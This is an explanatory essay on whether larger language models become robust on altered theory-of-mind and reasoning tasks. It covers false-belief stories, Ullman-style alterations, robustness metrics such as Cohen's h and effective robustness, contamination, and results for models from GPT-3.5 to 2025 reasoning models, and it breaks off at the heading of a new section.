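# Does scaling language models make their theory of mind and reasoning robust on unfamiliar tasks?

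## What scale and robustness mean, and how a gap is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large amount of writing. Companies and research groups use these networks to build systems that answer questions, write programs and hold conversations, and they compare the systems on standard tests called benchmarks. Many benchmarks resemble school exams. Others come from psychology, including tests of theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and use them to predict what those people will do. When applied to a language model, the term describes the model's answers and implies nothing about inner experience.

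A model can pass one of these tests and then fail a near copy of it. Tomer Ullman found this when he made small changes to belief stories on which Michal Kosinski had reported success, and the GSM-Symbolic experiments showed the same with school arithmetic. Even capitalisation and punctuation can change a model's answer. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, a passage on calculus and asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The passage contained the correct answer, no, but the model answered yes. It answered no when the researchers capitalised the first letter and left off the question mark, and when they typed the whole question in capitals. It answered yes when they capitalised the first letter and included the question mark.

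This model lacked robustness. A robust model's answer changes when the problem changes and stays the same when a change leaves the problem unaffected. Many people expect the failure to disappear as models grow. In *Brittlebench*, a study of how rewording affects test scores, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common response to such results, and they dispute it. Testing the expectation requires care in defining "grow" and measuring the failure.

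### Parameters, training and thinking time

Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 family, for instance, includes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Developers count training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

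With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded from training over 400 models that parameters and tokens should rise in equal proportion as the compute budget rises. To test this rule, the researchers built Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained it on four times as much text as the older Gopher, which has 280 billion. Both used the same training compute, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. Developers have since gone much further, because smaller models cost less to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. These two models have the same number of parameters but differ more than tenfold in training compute, so a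 chart of robustness against parameter count would place them at the same point on the parameter axis.

Thinking time, the computation a model uses on one question before answering, is separate from all of this and doesn't change the model's parameters. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) divides the methods into three kinds. Parallel methods draw many answers and take a vote or check each one. Sequential methods revise an answer step by step. In internal methods, the model adjusts the length of its own reasoning to the difficulty of the question. That reasoning is usually a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer.

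Training also happens in stages. Predicting text produces a base model, and post-training then tunes it on instructions, preferences or rewards. The result may be an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests, or a reasoning model, which has learned, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning has its own compute budget, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the number of attempts the model makes, their length and the number of updates as competing uses of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation while the model is being used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more training data. So when a newer model does better on altered questions, its size may explain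 little of the improvement.

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), an older Google experiment, shows how badly post-training can confuse a comparison between model sizes. It used PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, trained on the same data with the same procedure, so that only size varied. The researchers showed each model worked examples with the labels swapped, such as a glowing film review labelled "negative", and then asked it to label new items. Small models ignored the swap, but large ones followed it, and accuracy against the ordinary labels fell as low as 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The instruction-tuned versions never fell below 50% at any size, so tuning cancelled the effect of size on this task. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "bar", however, tuning helped, and the tuned 8-billion model nearly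 matched the untuned 62-billion one, which is almost eight times as large. A comparison between a small base model and a large tuned one would therefore not show how much of the difference came from size.

*LANTERN* (2026), a study of models on noisy and transformed test items, has the same difficulty. Its instruction-tuned models held up better than their base versions, which is a fair comparison because it is made within a model family. But its conclusion that scale alone does not ensure robustness is based partly on the poor results of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model that differs from the others in many ways besides size.

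Developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, so most clean comparisons of size come from open models. We can only infer whether those results also hold for the strongest systems.

### The false-belief task and its control

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard, and Maxi goes to the playground. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard and leaves. Maxi comes home and wants his chocolate. Where will he look?

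Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he did not see the chocolate being moved. To answer correctly, a listener has to distinguish where Maxi believes the chocolate is from where it really is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told stories of this kind to children in a 1983 study, whose abstract appears on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. When four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the chocolate's original place in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetting explains few of their errors.

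An experimenter can test a language model without conversing with it. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) give the model the story and an unfinished sentence about where the character thinks the object is. They then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two locations as the next word, and count the likelier one as its answer.

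The rule "name the place where the object started" gives the right answer to every false-belief story without any reasoning about beliefs. A true-belief control is therefore needed. It tells the same story, except that Maxi stays in the kitchen and watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer is the green cupboard and the rule fails. A shortcut is a rule like this one, a surface pattern that gives the right answer on the usual items without the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

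Child psychologists introduced the control to make sure that three-year-olds did not fail the false-belief story merely because stories with questions are hard for them, according to *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020). Three-year-olds pass the control. Children from about four to seven pass the false-belief story but fail the control, and children pass both only at eight to ten. Some psychologists took this to mean that four- to seven-year-olds rely on a shortcut, such as assuming that anyone who missed part of the action will make a mistake. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür ran seven experiments, and in some of them the difficulty went away, for example in certain conditions where the experimenter warned that some questions would be very easy ones for babies. They conclude that these children find the control question too trivial to take at face value.

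A failed control does not prove that a child or a model is using a shortcut, but a false-belief score is weak evidence of theory of mind without a true-belief control. Across the 17 open models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, larger models did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones, so testing only false-belief stories would have suggested steady progress with size.

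### How far a task departs from training

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, defines out-of-distribution generalisation as maintaining performance on data from a different distribution than the training data. This definition is hard to apply strictly to a model trained on a large part of the internet, especially since its developer may not disclose the corpus. In practice, experimenters take a familiar task and change it by a known amount.

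The smallest change is to reword the problem, with typos, paraphrases, or different names or numbers. The solution method stays the same, and usually so does the answer. Romanou and colleagues checked their rewordings using a language model as judge, together with three human annotators for the riskiest changes, and found that 99.8% of the judged items kept all the crucial information.

A larger change alters the rules of the problem or makes it longer. The PaLM experiment with swapped labels changed the rules. Sorting reviews is a familiar task, but the required answers were the reverse of the usual ones. In a longer problem, each step may be easy, but the model must carry out more of them without a mistake. The largest change is a new kind of problem, where the solver has to work out the rule from a few examples.

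Success at one distance from familiar tasks is weak evidence of success at another. The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that resistance to artificial noise and blur was at best weakly related to resistance to the differences found in newly collected photographs. Whether language models behave the same way has to be tested, but it would be rash to treat robustness to typos as robustness to new rules.

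### One pair of models, several verdicts

Suppose a small model correctly answers 40% of the original questions and 28% of the altered ones, while a large model correctly answers 90% and 75%. Has scale helped?

The absolute drop is the accuracy lost, in percentage points: 12 for the small model and 15 for the large one. By this measure, scale has made things slightly worse. The relative drop divides the loss by the original accuracy, which gives 12/40, or 30%, for the small model and 15/90, or 17%, for the large one. By this measure, scale has nearly halved the drop, even though the test results are the same.

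Counting errors reverses the conclusion again. The small model's errors rise from 60 to 72 in a hundred, a factor of 1.2, while the large model's rise from 10 to 25, a factor of 2.5. The increase in errors is the relevant measure for someone who relied on the large model because it was nearly always right.

Ackerman and colleagues object to the relative drop for two other reasons. It treats rises and falls differently, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a loss of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a gain of 700%. It is also undefined when the original score is zero and the altered one is not, which is very common when the drop is calculated for each question separately. They propose Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions p and q, equal to 2·arcsin(√q) − 2·arcsin(√p). It treats rises and falls alike and gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. For the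 two models here, h is 0.25 and 0.40 in magnitude, so it ranks them in the same order as the absolute drop.

Strict accuracy gives credit for an item only when the model gets every version of it right. Wimmer and Perner scored children this way, requiring them to succeed in both stories, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues do the same with two phrasings of each question. Strict accuracy cannot be calculated from the averages alone. The large model's could be anywhere from 65% to 75%, and the small model's anywhere from 0% to 28%, depending on how many questions each model answers correctly both before and after the change. Finding the exact figure requires item-by-item results, which many papers do not report.

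Then there is effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced because accuracy on the original test confuses every simpler comparison. In their example one model goes from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher altered score, yet it lost far more on the way. Their remedy is to ask what altered score one would expect from a model with a given original score, and to count only the surplus:

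ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the original and the altered test, and β is a baseline fitted to a set of ordinary models. The fit is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

In the example, we can assume that ordinary models all lose the same proportion of their odds as the small model does. Its odds fall from 40:60 to 28:72, which multiplies them by about 0.58. The large model starts at 9:1, so the baseline predicts 5.25:1, or 84%. It scored 75%, so its effective robustness is −9 points. This figure depends on how the ordinary models used for the baseline perform. If those with an original score of 90% typically fell to 70%, the large model's effective robustness would be +5 points.

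| Measure | Small model (40% → 28%) | Large model (90% → 75%) | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 12 points | 15 points | Small |
| Relative drop | 30% | 17% | Large |
| Growth in errors | ×1.2 | ×2.5 | Small |
| Cohen's h (size) | 0.25 | 0.40 | Small |
| Strict accuracy | 0–28% | 65–75% | Large |
| Effective robustness, baseline through the small model | 0 | −9 points | Small |

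Among image models with ordinary training, accuracy on the standard ImageNet test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a rebuilt version of it, and hardly any model did better on the rebuilt test than this baseline predicted. The main exceptions were trained on far more data and beat the baseline by 1 to 2 points. More data did not always produce this gain, since one model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the baseline.

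Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the ranking under this measure can reverse when models are trained on different data, because a test that is familiar to one model may be unfamiliar to another. Image models trained on ImageNet appeared to have a surplus of 3.9 points on one altered test when the baseline used only the other group's home test, but the surplus shrank to 0.6 when the baseline used both groups' home tests. This weakness matters a good deal for language models, because nearly all of them differ in their training data, and often nobody outside the company knows how.

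### Floor, ceiling and contamination

A model that scores 5% cannot drop by more than 5 points, so small models can look robust just because their accuracy was low to begin with. Guessing can make them look even more robust. If the questions in the example had four options, guessing alone would give 25%. The small model's fall from 40% to 28% would then be a loss of 12 of its 15 points above chance, or 80%, while the large model would have lost 15 of 65, or 23%. Subtracting chance would therefore turn the moderate advantage for scale in relative drop into a much larger one.

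A different problem arises near the ceiling, where two models that both score 99% on an easy original test may differ widely in ability without the test showing it. Log-odds magnify small differences in this region. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, so a couple of mislabelled questions can shift the prediction that effective robustness depends on.

Strict scores also fall as the number of versions grows. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each version, gets both right 81% of the time when there are two versions, but gets all of them right only 8% of the time when there are 24. A low strict score over many versions can therefore come from ordinary unreliability, without a weakness to any particular change.

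Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, inflates the original score and leaves the altered one mostly unchanged. If 10 of the large model's 90 points came from remembered answers, its real performance would fall from 80% to 75%, a drop of 5 points, and it would beat the small model on both the absolute and relative measures. Contamination also lowers effective robustness, because the inflated original score raises the score the model is predicted to get on the altered items. It affects strict accuracy least, because a model gets no credit for remembering an original item if it fails the altered version. Contamination can also close the gap without any gain in reasoning, since models may train on the altered items once those have been online for a while. Kouwenhoven and colleagues could rule out contamination for the OLMo models by searching the publicly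 released training data for their test stories, but outsiders cannot run that search for a closed model.

A drop in score reflects a fault in the model only if the altered items are not inherently harder than the originals. Checking this requires human scores on both versions, which many studies lack.

### What "scale alone closes the gap" predicts

Read literally, the claim is that a larger model of the same design, with more training and no other change, stops failing on near copies. If so, within a model family that shares its data and post-training, the absolute drop should shrink towards zero as size increases, and strict accuracy should approach accuracy on the original items. Control items should improve along with the famous ones. The pattern should also hold on items written after training ended, and for new rules and new kinds of problem as well as new wording. A separate test of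 claims about thinking time would keep the model fixed and vary the length of its reasoning.

The best case for the claim so far comes from Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine open models on six datasets, presenting each question in 24 ways, and measured how often a model gave the same answer all 24 times. Average accuracy explained 92% of the variation in this consistency. On a film-review task where every model scored between 95% and 97%, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%, compared with the 33% to 54% expected if errors were independent. They take this to mean that a model automatically becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it, so anything that raises accuracy, including size, will also make the model more robust.

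That chance baseline is easier to beat than it looks because it treats all questions as equally hard. A model that always gets the same 95% of questions right and the same 5% wrong is perfectly consistent without being especially robust. Giving the same wrong answer all 24 times also counts as consistent. The study covers only light rewording, but it does show that brittleness on a hard test need not mean brittleness everywhere, which is a reason to compare models on tasks they have roughly mastered.

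Romanou and colleagues report score drops by model size for the worst rewording in each of several categories, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. In the Llama 3.1 family, the average worst-case drop halved from 11.5 points at 8 billion parameters to 5.7 at 70 billion. The Qwen 3 family showed no clear trend, with drops of 4.6 points at 4 billion, 6.6 at 8 billion and 3.6 at 32 billion. Most of Llama's gain came from handling additions to the prompt better, such as stray quotation marks and blank lines. Drops from typos and spacing changes remained large in the bigger models. From smallest to largest, the two Llama models lost 9.4 and 7.1 points, and the three Qwen models lost 9.3, 8.5 and 7.5. Two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, lost 6.5 and 9.3 points to the same kind of change. Writing out a chain of thought reduced Claude's average drop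 under the most damaging word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38.

These numbers fit the weaker claim that scale helps somewhat with rewording better than they fit the strong one. The strong claim would be refuted if the drop stayed level or widened as models in a single family got larger, provided that the models scored well clear of floor and ceiling and that people found the changed items no harder than the originals. Gains on false-belief stories accompanied by losses on their controls would also count against it. If two models of equal size and training compute differ greatly because of their post-training, that counts against the word "alone" but leaves open whether size helps. A new closed model with a smaller gap than its predecessor cannot settle the question, since its developer may have changed the size, data, post-training and thinking time all at once.

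## False-belief stories with small changes

The argument over theory of mind in language models began with two short papers in early 2023. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that OpenAI's newest model at the time passed false-belief tests about as well as a nine-year-old child. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that the same model failed when he changed a few words in the tests.

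### Kosinski's forty stories

Kosinski used twenty transfer stories, like the one about Maxi's chocolate, and twenty contents stories, in which a container holds something other than what its label says and a character reads the label without having looked inside. The published versions were probably in the models' training data, so research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones. Each story also had a reversed version, with the two objects or places swapped, and each version came with one question about the facts and two about the character's belief. A model solved a story only if it got all six answers right.

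GPT-1, GPT-2 and the GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the tasks. The first version of the largest GPT-3 model, with an estimated 175 billion parameters, solved about 30%. Its January 2022 version solved 70%, and the November 2022 version, which Kosinski calls GPT-3.5, solved 93%. Kosinski concluded that the models' performance "clearly grows with their complexity and publication date" and saw no reason to expect it to level off. Nobody had tried to build the ability into these models, so he suggested that it arose as a by-product of better language skills.

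Size can explain only part of this rise. Increasing the parameter count from 6.7 to 175 billion raised the score from almost nothing to about 30%. The rise from 30% to 93% happened across three versions with the same estimated parameter count, so it must have come from something else OpenAI changed, such as the training data or post-training.

Kosinski revised the stories twice in 2023 after comments from reviewers, and *PNAS* published the work as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each story now had three true-belief controls. In the controls for a contents story, the character looks inside the container, or the label is correct, or someone she trusts tells her what is inside. In the controls for a transfer story, the character watches the move, or hears about it, or the object goes back to where it was. With the reversed versions, each story had eight scenarios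 and required sixteen answers, and a model had to get all sixteen right.

Under this rule, the January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 5% of the stories, GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score to the performance of six-year-olds. GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents stories and 60% of the transfer stories. By Kosinski's later count, GPT-3.5 had solved 90% of the original stories, but it solved 60% of the reworded ones, and 20% once the controls counted too. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75%, and Kosinski takes this smaller fall as a sign of robustness.

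GPT-3.5's score fell partly because adding the controls raised the number of correct answers needed per story from four to sixteen. If the controls were exactly as easy as the false-belief scenarios and errors were independent, a model that passed 60% of the time on four answers would pass 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the time on sixteen. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the time, so its drop does not show that it found the controls harder. On the same assumptions, GPT-3.5 answered about 90% of individual questions correctly and GPT-4 about 98%. These figures are rough because errors probably cluster within stories, but they suggest a smaller improvement than the rise in pass rate from 20% to 75%.

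### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman used two stories that Kosinski had printed as examples. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. Ullman made four changes to each story, all of which should make the original answer wrong to anyone who can reason about beliefs.

In Ullman's transparent-bag item, Sam finds a clear plastic bag she has never seen before. It holds popcorn and no chocolate, and its contents are visible from outside, but the label says "chocolate". Sam reads the label. When GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. A second sentence said that Sam is delighted with her find because she loves eating a certain food, and here the model preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate", by 58% to 36%. Ullman had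 at first reported a failure on both sentences, but he later found that an accidental double space in his prompt had changed the second answer to "chocolate".

For each of the eight alterations, the table gives the probability of the original answer, which is now wrong. The second sentence is about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look for the cat.

| Alteration | What has changed | Belief sentence | Second sentence |
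|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent bag | Sam can see the popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Unreadable label | Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| Trusted friend | A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes it | 97% | 81% |
| Sam's own label | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| Transparent containers | John can see where the cat is | 94% | 90% |
| "On" instead of "in" | The cat is on top of the box, and John looks around the room | 97% | 74% |
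| Phone call | Mark tells John that he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The other person | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 favored the answer that fits the famous version of the story in fifteen of the sixteen cases, as a model relying on a shortcut would. If it had merely lost track of a more complicated story, its errors would probably have been more scattered.

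Some items are better tests than others. When Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to expect popcorn or chocolate, so there is no right word for the model to supply. With the transparent containers, the worry is that John might not have looked at them yet, but GPT-3.5 made the same errors when Ullman specified that John looked carefully around the room.

GPT-4 avoided at least one of these failures. Kosinski's revised contents stories include a control much like the trusted-friend story, in which a cousin phones Sam and tells her to ignore the label. GPT-4 gave "popcorn" a probability of 99.6%. It also solved 90% of the contents stories, which it could not have done without passing this control on nearly all of them. According to Kosinski, the models' training data dated from before September 2021, more than a year before Ullman's paper, so GPT-4 is unlikely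 to have learned the answer from that paper.

### How much a failure should count

Ullman argues that the eight failures on two stories should outweigh the score of 93%. He imagines a machine that answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to average the results and call the machine 99% competent at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it has memorised a table of answers and has no general method.

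Suppose a general reasoner passes 95% of familiar stories and 90% of altered ones, while a model that relies on a shortcut passes 95% of familiar stories and 10% of altered ones. Twenty successes on familiar stories are equally likely for both, so they provide no evidence about which one we are testing. One failure on an altered story is nine times as likely for the model that relies on a shortcut. Ullman is therefore right that a single failure can outweigh many successes, if the successes all come from items that a shortcut can solve.

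The factor of nine depends on a competent reasoner almost always passing the altered story. If the new wording is confusing and a competent reasoner passes only 40% of the time, failure is only one and a half times as likely for the model with the shortcut as for the competent reasoner. So it matters how people do on these items. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave Ullman-style alterations to 757 people and to GPT models. The models did poorly, as in the earlier work, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. Both groups had been close to perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. At least some of the changes are evidently less trivial than Ullman's title implies, and failure on those is weak evidence that a model relies on a shortcut.

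Kosinski also objects that Ullman altered only two of forty stories, and that a few hand-picked failures cannot show how often a model fails. This objection is fair because Ullman did not list every variation he tried. Kosinski adds that a model might fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs, just as poor children once failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was. GPT-3.5, for example, might not understand transparency.

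Ullman chose not to provide a larger test because he worried about contamination. He also expected larger models to pass his variations eventually, but he did not think this would settle whether they have theory of mind. In his view, people reasonably judge whether something has a mind by how it produces its behaviour as well as by the behaviour itself.

### Why a transparent container misleads GPT-4

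Natalie Shapira and colleagues systematically tested models on Kosinski's stories with Ullman's changes in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), report that GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on Shapira's transparent-container items, with both getting 18.8% right. The models chose between two foods, so guessing would have given 50%. Scores this far below chance mean that the models consistently chose the food named on the label.

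Pi and colleagues then tried to find the step where the models went wrong. They took fourteen transparent-container stories and added one piece of information at a time, reasoning that if a model is missing an inference, stating it in the text should correct its answer. They collected twenty answers from each model for each wording of each story.

They first tried to make the physical facts clearer. GPT-3.5 scored 22% and GPT-4 scored 20% on the unchanged stories, and neither replacing "transparent" with "see-through" nor adding that anyone could see inside the container made a significant difference. Next they made the character look at the container after reading the label, which raised the scores to 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. When she looked before reading the label, the scores were 33% and 36%. Finally they wrote that she looks at the container and recognises what is inside, which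 raised GPT-3.5 to 54% and GPT-4 to 90%.

The last change also made the story longer and mentioned the character's mental state, and either could have helped by itself. Pi and colleagues tested both possibilities with GPT-4, which scored 27% when the character recognised what the label said and 56% when she "visualizes" the contents. Most of the gain therefore came from stating that she recognised the food. GPT-4 could use this fact when the story stated it, but did not infer it from the transparent container.

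These errors could reflect a failure to reason about minds or a lack of physical common sense. Pi and colleagues describe the missing step as a common-sense inference, and Strachan and colleagues point out that Ullman's changes mix physical facts with beliefs. If GPT-4's problem had been understanding transparency, stating that anyone could see inside should have helped, but it didn't. The experiment therefore points more definitely to a failure to infer what a person knows from what she is in a position to see. Psychologists who study theory of mind in children treat this inference as part of the subject, so it seems wrong to classify the error as one about physics. The failure is narrow, though, because GPT-4 did well on Kosinski's open-container control, where the character explicitly opens the bag and looks in.

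GPT-3.5's failures are harder to diagnose because it stayed near chance even when the story almost gave away the answer. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at using explicit statements of what a character perceived, but no better at inferring this when the story left it out. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from its parameter count.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They found a group of attention heads (components that carry information between words) that track whether a representation no longer matches the current state of the world. The same heads do this for a character's false belief and for an outdated photograph, which complicates the distinction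 between reasoning about minds and reasoning about other things. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have similar heads, those heads might respond to the mismatch between label and contents whether or not Sam can see through the bag. This is a conjecture, because the study was of a different model. Sahin and colleagues also leave open whether Qwen has other mechanisms specific to beliefs.

### Ten kinds of change on older open models

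Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, extended Ullman's method to ten classes of change. They wrote seven base scenarios by hand, altered each in up to ten ways, and generated sixteen questions per story from Kosinski's templates, 1,088 in total. Only one in eight asks about the belief in the main version of the story, and the rest are controls, reversals and questions about the facts.

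The six models are now old, dating from 2023 and early 2024, and have between 33 and 132 billion parameters. Vicuna 33B and Yi 34B scored below 50% on the unaltered false-belief questions when answering directly, which makes their losses hard to interpret. The table shows how many percentage points the other four lost on each class. On unaltered stories, Llama 2 70B scored 62%, Mixtral 93%, Llama 3 70B 100% and DBRX 79%. The last two columns give the average accuracy of all six models, the first for direct answers and the second for answers with a written chain of thought.

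| Change to the story | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Llama 3 | DBRX | Average, direct | Average, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 67% | 90% |
| Transparent container | 33 | 86 | 57 | 36 | 39% | 44% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 42 | 73 | 80 | 41 | 33% | 24% |
| Character cannot understand the label | 49 | 43 | 75 | 16 | 35% | 27% |
| Character filled or labelled the container | 8 | 50 | 57 | 14 | 46% | 50% |
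| Question about another character | gain of 3 | 24 | 7 | 0 | 72% | 77% |
| Object changes by itself, as fruit ripens | 2 | 33 | 50 | 19 | 56% | 44% |
| Irrelevant details | 4 | 29 | 0 | 14 | 67% | 79% |
| Character relies on past experience | 7 | 43 | 33 | 45 | 51% | 52% |
| Tip from a known liar | 28 | 43 | 33 | 45 | 36% | 61% |
| Clue from someone's tastes | 12 | 79 | 50 | 50 | 38% | 26% |

Each score for a single model is based on at most fourteen questions. Llama 3's 43% on transparent containers has a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 67%, so small differences between scores are not meaningful. The broad pattern is more reliable. Most models' scores fell only slightly when the change was an irrelevant detail or a question about another character, but fell a lot when it affected what a character could see. Nickel and colleagues attribute this to weak spatial reasoning, but the SCALPEL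 results suggest that models may instead struggle to infer what someone knows from what they can see. Nickel and colleagues also collected no human scores, and given Strachan's results, we can't assume that people would find every class easy.

The two Llama models have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text and changed its post-training. On the altered stories, Llama 2 scored 45% and Llama 3 scored 58%. Llama 3 also did better on the standard stories, but its score fell 42 points on the altered ones, compared with 17 for Llama 2. Some of this difference is a floor effect, because Llama 2 was already close to guessing on the standard stories. Still, the extra training improved performance on the standard story much more than on its variations. The other models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size. A battery of 192 passages that researchers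 have given to dozens of open models is better suited to that.

Chain of thought had a similar effect. It raised the average on unaltered stories by 22 points, but the average over all the false-belief questions by only 4, and it made the models worse on four of the ten classes. Nickel and colleagues had marked the correct belief after every sentence of every story, so they could check the written steps as well as the answers. Correct steps correlated with correct answers, with coefficients from 0.31 to 0.58, which suggests that many of the errors began in the reasoning. Nickel and colleagues used an example in the prompt to show the models how to write out their steps. The researchers left out reasoning models because they could not control the form of those models' reasoning.

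### Reasoning models on newly written stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested the reasoning models GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. Ullman's stories had been online for years, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles and scored the models' answers to fourteen questions about seven of the new stories. A correct answer with correct reasoning earned 1 point, and a nearly correct response earned 0.5.

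Claude was the only model whose thinking could be switched off completely. It averaged 0.71 with thinking and 0.50 without. Because the parameters stayed the same, this comparison is much cleaner than any between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With thinking on, Claude also scored full marks on the see-through box, the kind of item that GPT-4 had got wrong four times out of five. GPT-5 averaged 0.68, and the other two models averaged 0.64.

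Claude without thinking often came close to the right answer. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, and explained that the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer and said he would remember the toys. De Haan and colleagues gave half marks for this kind of correction. They conclude that thinking mostly helps a model reach a solution already within its ability, and does not give it a new form of reasoning about minds. Claude's correction fits that view, although being asked "why?" after a wrong answer is itself a hint.

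Nearly every model failed two of the seven stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In both stories, Adu then comes back and enters the room. The expected answers are the aquarium and the suitcase, since the flower is in plain view. GPT-5 earned half marks on the first story, and all other scores on the two stories were zero.

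The wording in the appendix does not determine these answers. Neither story says that Adu looks around or notices the flower. Both say that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question in both is where he will look for the flower, which suggests that he hasn't seen it yet. A reader could reasonably answer that he will look where he left it. Ullman's version of the second story avoided this problem by stating that John looks around the room. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because the solution requires picturing the scene, but their items cannot show whether the models failed for that reason or gave answers that the text reasonably supports.

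Claude called the suitcase story "a classic false belief task" and went straight to the standard answer. The possibility that Adu would see the flower on entering does not appear in its reasoning summary. The answer may be defensible, but Claude seems to have reached it by recognising a type of problem.

Without these two stories, Claude scores 1.00 with thinking and 0.70 without, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini score 0.90, and GPT-5 scores 0.85. Most of the marks GPT-5 lost were on another doubtful question, about which way a driver who cannot read will turn at a road sign. On the questions with clear answers, the reasoning models of 2025 made few of the mistakes that Ullman found in GPT-3.5. Ten questions are too few to rule out failures elsewhere, and newer models have since replaced all of these models.

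Longer thinking looks less helpful in a larger set of results. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 on a reworded collection of transfer stories with true-belief controls. Raising the reasoning-effort setting of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high increased its accuracy on false-belief questions from 62.5% to 99.5%, but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 65.5% to 28.5%. Its overall average was 64% at both settings. At high effort, the larger o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true-belief questions and stayed near 97% on false-belief questions, so it did not show this trade-off. Even so, it did worse on true-belief questions than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model and scored 80.5%. Gong and colleagues also report that longer thinking hurt performance on more complicated belief questions.

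Most of Ullman's altered stories are in effect true-belief stories, because the character has seen or heard the truth. Thinking therefore helped Claude on much the same kind of question where it hurt o3-mini. The experiments used different models and different stories, so we cannot tell which of these differences explains the opposite results.

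## Belief tests repeated across dozens of open models

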